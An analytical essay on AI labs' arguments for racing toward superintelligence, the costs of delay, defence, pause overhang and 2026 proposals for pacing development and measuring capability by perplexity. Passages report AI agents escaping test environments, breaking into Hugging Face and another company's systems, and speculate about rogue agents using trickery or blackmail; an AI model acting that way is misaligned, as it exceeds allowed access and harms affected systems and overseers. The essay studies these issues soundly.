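| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A rival has one clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
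| A close rival is careless | No specific commitment, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The replaceability argument is about the case in the last row, which is also where a race would be most dangerous. A single careless rival would release Anthropic from any firm duty to wait. If several labs had policies like this one, each could continue because it doubted the others, even if all of them would rather stop.

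Karnofsky defends the change on the merits. He reports that Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable probability that models will arrive within two years that would probably have triggered the old policy's hardest requirements. He believes the company could have met those requirements in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He thinks most people would see a pause as crying wolf if it came before the evidence of danger was convincing, though he allows that a lone pause to raise the alarm could someday be the best option. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises the worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If practices spread by example, as Amodei believes, weakening a safety policy could spread that way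 too.

Anthropic has since shown that it can wait a little. In November it delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). Its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Six weeks is too short to show much about how a year-long pause would hurt the company.

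### When a careful lab lowers the risk

Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if only careless labs are building it. A careful lab then joins them and has a 50% chance of building it first. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The overall risk falls to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

But the new lab also adds competition. Its rivals respond by raising more money, shortening their tests and releasing models earlier, which leaves everyone less time to work on safety. Joining lowers the overall risk only if the lost time adds less than five percentage points to it. If each lost year adds two points, the careful lab still lowers the risk as long as it brings superintelligence forward by less than two and a half years.

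The lab can't easily improve its chance of finishing first without also bringing the date forward. If it goes slowly to avoid provoking anyone, that chance might drop to a quarter. The risk is then 17.5% before any speeding up, and the lab can bring the date forward by only 15 months before the added risk cancels the benefit. If it hurries to improve its chances, it uses up the margin faster.

This also assumes that only the first developer matters. In January Amodei wrote that the worst AI companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices. If a careless lab finishes a few months later and can still cause a catastrophe, the careful lab's lead is worth less than five points, unless it uses those months to protect everyone else or persuades other labs to copy its methods.

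A group that decides not to build AI can campaign for a joint halt instead. Suppose that a lab's joining the race adds three points to the risk but still lowers it by two points overall, and that a joint halt would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. The campaigning group would do more good than the lab if it raised the chance of a halt by about 14 percentage points. That is a lot for one group to achieve. A group with the money and fame of a frontier lab would have a better chance, but it might never have acquired them without building AI.

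### Did the careful labs speed up the race?

OpenAI started as a reaction to Google, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk launched xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each new company added to the competition for the same researchers and chips. ChatGPT clearly sped up that competition. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

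Anthropic's restraint is a point in its favour, and what followed supports the single-actor claim, since one lab's waiting did not stop another from releasing a chatbot. But that other lab was OpenAI, which Altman had proposed as the better alternative to Google. Nobody can observe a world without OpenAI, and Google or someone else would surely have released a good chatbot eventually. OpenAI still likely brought the commercial race forward, perhaps by a year or more, which its founders are unlikely to have intended when they set out to make AI safer.

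Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to run its Race to the Top, and so encourages rivals to run both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers the "top" far from safe enough. He adds that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he says it works less well. If it works nearly as well, Anthropic could keep most of the benefit while pushing the frontier forward much less.

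### Can every lab be the careful one?

For the argument to work, a lab has to be safer than whoever would take its place, though not the safest in the world. If a departing lab's customers and staff spread evenly among the others, that lab has to be safer than their average, which can't be true of every lab.

When several labs overestimate how much their care reduces the risk, their mistakes add up. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and three labs join one after another. Each believes that its care will cut the risk by five points and that its competition will add three, so each expects to lower the risk by two. But each is only slightly more careful than the labs already there, so its care cuts the risk by one point while its competition still adds three. After all three have joined, the risk is 26%. None of the labs is dishonest, and each would be right to join if it were as careful as it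 believes.

There are reasons to doubt these opinions. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). OpenAI's incident was more serious, but Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic until August, thinks Anthropic avoided a similar one partly by luck (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

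It is fair to reply that a mission statement is only words and that Anthropic publishes a great deal about its failures. Outsiders can compare what the labs publish, but the argument depends on what the labs would do under pressure, and there is no way yet to compare that.

### Does replaceability excuse taking part?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work and hates chemical weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who looks only at consequences will tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice overlooked the importance of George himself making the weapons, against his deepest convictions.

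Unlike a careful AI lab, George can work slowly. The lab has to keep up with its rivals or lose the position that was supposed to justify building AI. So someone who thinks George should take the job can still doubt whether the lab should join the race.

Another objection is that almost nobody has agreed to the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everybody. A lab that lowers the risk from 20% to 18% has helped the people at risk if its numbers are right, but it chose those numbers itself. A government or an outside inspector could check them, which would help to answer this objection without requiring the lab to close.

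METR proposed a demanding version of the argument in 2023, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes. A developer could keep going past its own safety limits if it believed that others' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that language, because he thinks the evidence will stay unclear for a long time. But the conditions address a weakness in the argument, because a lab that says it builds AI only because others won't stop ought to be trying hard to get them to stop, and people can check whether it is.

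Amodei seems to accept the argument only up to a point. In November he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Under that argument, a lab that made a catastrophe slightly less likely should carry on if others would, however bad the odds. His promise makes sense only if there are some risks a company shouldn't help create, even when someone else will create them.

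### Leaving and staying

Employees face the same choice on a smaller scale. Benton describes safety researchers who feel they must either stop and let "less conscientious people take their place" or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so leaving cost him a good deal of money.

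According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the labs' safety work can't withstand the pressure to compete, that researchers see the danger but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He did not accuse the labs of faking their safety work. Many colleagues had agreed with him about the risks before he left. He told TIME, in an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, that they stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. He thinks the labs might agree to coordinate. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* reports his view that dangerous incidents could make such a deal more realistic, and that a temporary halt might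 be necessary in extreme circumstances.

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he replied, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but said it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. Hubinger still works there. His candid reply shows how little Anthropic's claim to be the careful lab may amount to, since the company could be more careful than all its rivals and still not know how to build superintelligence safely.

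Amodei's November essay is the closest the company's leadership has come to an answer. He recalls asking himself early in his career whether to work on AI, and says he still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

In an open letter published in the newsletter Transformer on October 8, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI research, asks safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs. He admits he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He also rejects the claim that America must beat China and each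 American lab's claim that only it would use the technology morally, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely.

Bengio also uses Altman's own words against him. In September, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all addressed the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race". Altman told the council, "We have a choice in front of us," though eleven years earlier he had told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop developing AI. In his letter, Bengio replies that the labs' leaders don't act like people who believe they have a choice.

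The obvious objection to his call is the replaceability argument. If everyone who worries about safety leaves, people who don't worry will run the labs. The strength of this objection depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure slowed Anthropic very slightly and did not reduce its safety research. When an alignment researcher leaves, the lab may go just as fast with fewer people looking for problems. Bengio addressed his letter to people who put safety first. Many of them do alignment research, so the case for leaving is weaker for them.

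It is stronger if they have somewhere useful to go. Bengio offers LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Benton went to METR. He thinks governments won't be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing, and he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

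## Benefits, the cost of delay and the need for defence

OpenAI gave two reasons in 2023 for building superintelligence. The first was that it would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today", and the second was that its development would be difficult to stop. A lab could give the first reason even if every government were ready to sign a ban.

### The promised benefits

In 2023 OpenAI pointed to early gains in education, creative work and personal productivity, and predicted "astonishing" economic growth. It promised more in 2026. In April, Altman (2026) described in *Our principles* a future of "universal prosperity" in which everyone can have an excellent life, though he added that governments may need new economic models to share the gains. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compared AI in *Built for broad benefit* to the electricity that reached rural American towns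 in the 1920s. They wrote that electricity and related technologies were a large part of the reason the average lifespan rose by about 23 years by the end of the century. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also proposes limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.

The comparison with electricity leaves out the main difficulty, which is that AI, unlike electricity, might cause human extinction. OpenAI also says little about how AI would bring about this prosperity.

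In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei reasons that a data centre full of AI geniuses would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

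Amodei doubts they could manage a hundred times as fast. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries have to wait for others. Clinical trials are slow too, but he blames this largely on drugs that barely work, because researchers must test them on huge numbers of patients to detect any effect. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. He calls his predictions educated guesses.

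In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. A year later Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that forecast was much too cautious. Ball (2026) writes in *The Silent Consensus* that AI systems also found critical security flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, in what some people call "Black October". Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, though he was giving his own views. These results make Amodei's claim about the supply of ideas more believable than it was in 2024. They are weaker evidence for his medical timetable, because a computer can check a proof without waiting years to see how people age.

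Both results also came from models that fall short of superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence needn't take those models away. This is the main objection to the benefits case. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, raised it in August in a press statement calling for a pause on advanced AI, in which he said that "controllable AI tools" could bring scientific breakthroughs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One of Amodei's own examples, the protein-shape prediction program AlphaFold, supports Aguirre's point. It won its creators a Nobel Prize, and Amodei describes it as "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

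Amodei answers that he has in mind a virtual biologist, not a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments, direct the people or robots who run them, and invent new methods, none of which AlphaFold can do. But it wouldn't need to be superhuman at hacking, persuasion or AI research. Nobody knows whether a lab could train it without also giving it those abilities, since planning a year of experiments takes much the same skills as planning anything else. Narrower AI could probably deliver much of the medical progress, but more slowly, and people would die in the meantime.

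### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would either prevent all those deaths or kill everyone. If it were delayed by a year, 60 million people would die whom it might have saved. But each percentage point the delay took off the risk of it killing everyone would save 80 million people on average (1% of 8 billion). So for people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by at least 0.75 percentage points (60/80).

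This overstates the loss when the risk is high, because the people who die during the wait would have lived only if the launch had gone well. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. On that estimate, launching at once would save only half of the 60 million on average, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.38 percentage points. More generally, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed.

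Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyses much more elaborate versions of this trade-off. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die anyway. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

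Very few people would accept those odds. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, a launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would roughly break even if the other three lived for 1,400 years each. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years matter less to people who already have many, and this leads to somewhat more caution.

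The 97% figure applies only when the alternative is never building superintelligence. When Bostrom includes delay as an option, the best delay is typically no more than a few years. If safety research goes very quickly, there is no need to wait long, and if it goes very slowly, waiting achieves little. In his models, a long wait is best mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses steadily but not quickly.

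Bostrom's basic timing model, however, overstates the harm of short delays. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so one person in 40 dies each year. That would be 200 million deaths a year, but the figure he gives elsewhere in the paper, 170,000 a day, comes to about 62 million. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk by 2 points. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during that year cancel the gain, because the loss is 2.5% × 80%, or 2 points, and his formula recommends launching after about eight months. At the real death rate the loss is only 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for roughly a decade (a little less after allowing for the ageing of people now alive).

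Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If 800 billion people would otherwise live after us, extinction would prevent all those lives, while a year's delay would prevent hardly any. A cut in extinction risk of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would then justify the delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right on this view. He leaves this view out of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and a note above the online version warns that the missing analysis "might never get done". Delay would still be risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end civilisation while people waited, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

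The sum also changes if narrower AI could provide the benefits. If it would prevent half of the 60 million deaths anyway, the 0.75 points become 0.38. Bostrom accepts the principle. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, with fewer lives lost than in a ten-year wait today. He doubts that AI on the way to AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and time to reach patients, but a superintelligence's cures would need trials too.

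It is hardest to estimate how much a year of waiting would cut the risk. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers will have the real system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Pachocki's experience partly supports him. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that alignment has generally progressed together with AI itself. For example, researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in words. But he also reports that this monitoring, which OpenAI relies on mainly to check its models, is becoming less reliable as the models improve.

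Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, Bostrom's pause at the end would be too short, and it would also come when the leading lab had most to gain from carrying on. Bostrom concedes that the leading lab is only a few months ahead.

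According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, doesn't want it sooner and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent". The label is a little unfair, since Bostrom recommends a pause, though in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI faster than would otherwise happen.

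### AI as a defence against AI

Pachocki believes the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, so they will be able to affect much of the world without a physical body. If someone trains a very capable agent to do harm, it may go further than its operator intended. Some agents will pursue their own goals and will get people to help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. AI may also help people engineer pathogens. Pachocki concludes that "powerful, aligned AI" will have to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

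The October security flaws illustrate Ball's point. AI found them, and engineers hurried to fix them before attackers could use the same abilities. Ball expects the next dangerous capabilities to set off similar rushes.

His prediction also shows a weakness in the argument, because each new model gives attackers abilities that create the need for the next defence. Defenders need AI at least as good as the attackers' AI, but not necessarily superintelligence. If a halt covered everybody, attackers would be limited to roughly today's models, and defenders could keep using the best of those to find and repair flaws. They would still have plenty to do, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but this is mainly a reason to use more of today's AI for repairs. Some defences don't depend on smarter AI. Altman wants countermeasures that work against any pathogen,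 and better air filtration in public buildings would be one.

The argument from the need for defence is much stronger if a halt doesn't include everyone. A government that expects a hostile state to have far better AI in three years can't rely on the models it has now. But because the need for defence depends on whether rivals would stop too, it isn't a fully separate reason for the labs to continue.

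AI used for defence also has to be aligned, or it becomes another threat. Pachocki admits that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He discusses a failure at OpenAI this summer, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training, and agents that do this would be unreliable for defence.

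Pachocki writes that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But he gives no test for distinguishing necessary defensive work from racing. It would be hard to devise one, because a lab can describe almost any improvement in its models as a gain for defenders.

### Superintelligence for everyone

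Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks the greatest danger is that too few people will control superintelligence. He takes its arrival for granted, writing in July that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He set out the full argument on August 10 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The timing was awkward because one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Associated Press, 2026).

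Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. In the same way, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their own systems. He doesn't believe in a single benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and no machine could satisfy them all. So he thinks the most dangerous course is for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

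This works best where defence can keep up with attack. A software company can repair a flaw before most attackers find it. Defence is harder in biology, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that if harmful cases start to appear, "we should adjust our strategy", but the first case might be a pandemic. OpenAI also wants power spread widely, but in a post introducing its AI Futures work, it rejects a world in which any malicious person can "trivially cause great harm to thousands or millions".

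Zuckerberg himself acknowledges that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't devote plenty of compute to this will fall behind. He suggests that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. At that ratio, a system running on 1% of the world's compute would match everyone else's combined, and it could become the single dominant superintelligence he fears. He hopes that several labs will reach this point at about the same time and keep most of their compute working for ordinary people. But holding 99% of the compute would offer little protection against such a system unless rivals could copy the improvement quickly. Zuckerberg says they now copy most innovations within months, which may be too slow when the leader is improving itself.

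Zuckerberg also compares a few people having superintelligence with everyone having it, and leaves out the possibility that nobody has it. A ban that worked would prevent a monopoly too. It would give its enforcers a good deal of power, and someone with his distrust of central authority could reasonably object to that. But it wouldn't stop Meta from providing personal tutors and business software.

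### The jump after a pause

Some opponents of a pause worry about an overhang, a jump in capability once the pause ends. Bostrom lists it among many ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models. In the extreme version of this worry, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can control it.

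The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. The DeepMind researchers estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would be about 1,000 times as large after a three-year pause that stopped only the training of new models. If spending on chips also stopped growing and research on algorithms made no progress, effective compute would grow only because chips got cheaper. At the present rate, that would multiply it by 1.5 a year, making it about 3.4 times as large after three years.

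However, effective compute would also grow a thousandfold in three years without a pause. The pause adds no compute and may well reduce it. People lose the experience of living with the intermediate models, but they get three more years to work on safety. The governments that imposed the pause could also end it gradually, by raising a limit on the size of training runs each year. The danger is greater if the pause collapses, since every lab would then rush to use whatever chips it had.

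The chips also might not pile up. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would frighten investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding during which only slow improvements in chips would push AI forward. The writer wants superintelligence and fears that a pause would mean never getting it. But if investment did collapse, labs would have far less unused compute when the pause ended. Opponents of pausing can warn of a slump or a huge stockpile, but each makes the other less likely.

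## The labs' 2026 position: keep building, within agreed limits

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building frontier AI were asking for a way to slow its development. They still wanted more capable models, and Amodei, for one, still rejected a halt. But they had come to think that labs and governments could agree on how fast AI should advance, and perhaps on how capable it should become.

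### The employees' statement

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, a number that later rose to 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

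The signers warn that AI research done by AI could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want these tools to exist in case the world needs them, but none of them promised to slow down. The request is modest enough that people with quite different views could agree to it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

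The statement gives two reasons why nobody is slowing down already. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the single-actor claim. The world also lacks the means "today" to slow down together, which is close to the practical claim but limited to the present. If coordination is impossible only because nobody has built the tools, the practical claim could stop being true once somebody builds them.

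### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the field must slow down, though in January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

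These reasons don't remove the obstacles Amodei had listed in January. China was still competing, AI was still worth trillions of dollars, and the White House still didn't want to lose its lead. The main change was in his view of the danger. So when he called a slowdown untenable, he probably meant in part that it wasn't worth the trouble, a judgement people can revise in a few months.

He also explained that he had seen little sense in the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 because researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. The models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. But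 the same reasoning could justify putting off a pause at any stage, since next year's models will be more instructive still, so the case for taking extra time now holds only if the danger has started to grow faster than researchers' understanding.

His plan has three steps, which labs and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
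2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such a deal, so this step needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).

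For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

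The comparison with missile caps is helpful only up to a point, because the advantage from cheating on a speed limit compounds. A country that hid ten extra missiles gained very little, since its rival could still retaliate. But if everyone agrees to double their AI's capability once a year and one country secretly doubles it every six months, that country's AI will be eight times as capable as the others' after three years. A speed limit would therefore need better, or at least faster, inspection than a missile cap.

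Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he turned the plan into five principles for a US law. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators in their offices. The law would also govern the pace of the frontier as a whole and put a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, a lab would have to wait before using it to help build better ones. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

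### The Security Council and the White House

Altman took the same idea to the UN Security Council later in September and said that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Standards are weaker than limits, because a lab can meet them and still develop AI as fast as it likes. But he was addressing governments, which can bind companies that wouldn't agree voluntarily.

On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more favorable, saying the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators.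 Altman points out that the labs agreed under it to establish common standards and best practices. So the accord does little to restrain the companies, but it gives them an official reason to negotiate with one another.

### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI went further on November 30 in Altman and Brockman's post *People must remain in control of the future*. It presents OpenAI's core belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control, as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to build smarter AI because AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening national security. But they write that "we would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

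They propose two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which can rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second is that a lab should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold.

The first principle rests on Altman and Brockman's claim that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. AI companies have seldom said this, and for years they described the technical problem as alignment. If Altman and Brockman are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building a superintelligence, however large.

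A limit "relative to people" is hard to define, though, because people with AI assistants can do much more than people without them. If regulators count what people can do with assistants, better AI raises the limit, which then allows still better AI. Otherwise, the limit may hardly move for decades. Altman seems to expect it to move. On a podcast released on December 6, he said the limit needn't last forever "because I think people will get smarter".

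In the same interview he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found the need for limits hard to accept. He said he was not very confident that a lab could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people, and that it needed limits on "how fast and how far" it could go (Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

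Amodei's waiting period limits how fast labs advance. It doesn't forbid any particular system, so a lab that follows it will still reach superintelligence, but later. OpenAI's first principle limits how capable AI can become, and in effect it bans everything above the limit until somebody raises it. If governments set the first limit at the level of the best human experts, the rule would in effect prohibit superintelligence. Altman and Brockman evidently have a higher limit in mind, since they write about how smart superintelligence should become, not whether it should exist.

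### Measuring a model by its perplexity

A limit needs a unit of measurement, and Pachocki (2026) proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days before the November post. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. It reads part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from this stage, and that the later stages mostly put it to use.

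Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 12.5%, the typical probability is their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.125), or 25%. Perplexity is one divided by this number, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had to pick from four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1.

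OpenAI tracks the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on a set of internal code that it keeps out of training. The figures below come from Pachocki's post, except for the perplexities in the middle column, which are calculated from the loss assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT |
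| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects |

The number falls only from 2.7 to 2.1 between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a system that does original mathematics. Small measurement errors would therefore matter a great deal, and a carelessly chosen limit could allow several generations of models or none.

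Perplexity has an advantage over the usual proposal of limiting compute. The perplexity score reflects improvements in training methods that a compute limit doesn't account for, such as a method that trains an equally good model with a third of the computation. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better guide than compute alone. His colleague Ajeya Cotra calls it a natural metric for setting limits. Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

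The main problem is that perplexity doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. Labs then train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

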